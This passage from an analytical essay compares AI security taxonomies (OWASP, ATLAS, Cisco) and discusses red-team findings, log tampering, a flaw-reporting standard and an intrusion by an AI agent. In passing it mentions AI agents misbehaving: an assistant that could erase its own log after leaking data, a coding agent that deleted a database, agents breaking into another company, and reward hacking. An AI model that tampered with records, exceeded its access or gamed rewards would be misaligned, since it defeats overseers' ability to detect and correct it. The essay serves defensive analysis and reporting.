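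*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) checks OWASP's LLM list, ATLAS and Cisco's taxonomy for eight classes of attack from a two-week experiment in which 20 researchers tried to mislead working AI agents. Seven of the classes have a counterpart in at least one of the three. The eighth, repudiation and record tampering, has none. It covers cases in which someone alters the record of an action or can later deny having taken it.

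This gap matters for every other finding because findings depend on records. If the travel agency's assistant can edit its own log, it could email out the passenger list and erase the record, and an investigator might never know there was a leak to label.

Kodathala's comparison has limits. His paper is dated July 2026 but cites 2025 editions of all three taxonomies. ATLAS had grown considerably by the paper's date, and he didn't include OWASP's agentic list. ATT&CK has techniques for attackers who delete logs on ordinary computers, so an analyst has some label to use. Kodathala also presents a product-like remedy for the gap, a gateway that keeps a tamper-evident log, which gives him a reason to stress the gap. But his table is easy to check against the current editions, and MITRE or OWASP could easily correct the omission.

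### One report for safety and security failures

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers use a standard form to report flaws in general-purpose AI systems, whether the flaws concern safety or security. Developers would accept these reports through broad disclosure programmes, with legal protection for the people who submit them. The paper also calls for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

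In the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI had the records that could identify the agent. A shared channel could have put the two companies in touch. But OpenAI's own monitoring didn't flag the suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, so OpenAI might have had nothing to contribute before then.

Organizations can use a common form without agreeing on a common category. The form could have fields for what happened, whether an attacker was involved ("yes", "no" or "unknown") and what caused the failure, with room for labels from any framework. Hugging Face could have filled in the first field on 16 July and left the third blank until OpenAI published its investigation.

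Putting everything into one broader vocabulary has a higher price. Nguyen and colleagues define an AI security issue as any "adversarial or accidental" condition that undermines the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and in turn its trustworthiness. That definition is suitable for finding problems nobody has catalogued, but it would make a poor category for a dashboard. Suppose the travel agency counts attacks and wrong answers together:

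| | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 50 | +25% |
| All "AI security issues" | 50 | 55 | +10% |

The total suggests that security got slightly worse, even though successful attacks fell by half. Cisco's taxonomy also combines attacks with harmful content, so its users avoid this error only if they keep the lower-level codes when they add up findings.

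ASI10 already has a milder form of the problem, since it covers both a coding agent that deleted a database and a group of agents that broke into another company. OWASP could keep the category and add narrower entries beneath it, as ATLAS does with sub-techniques. OpenAI's four patterns would be a reasonable first draft of those entries. Ticket systems that support only ASI10 could still file findings under it, and researchers looking for cases of reward hacking could find them without reading every ASI10 case.
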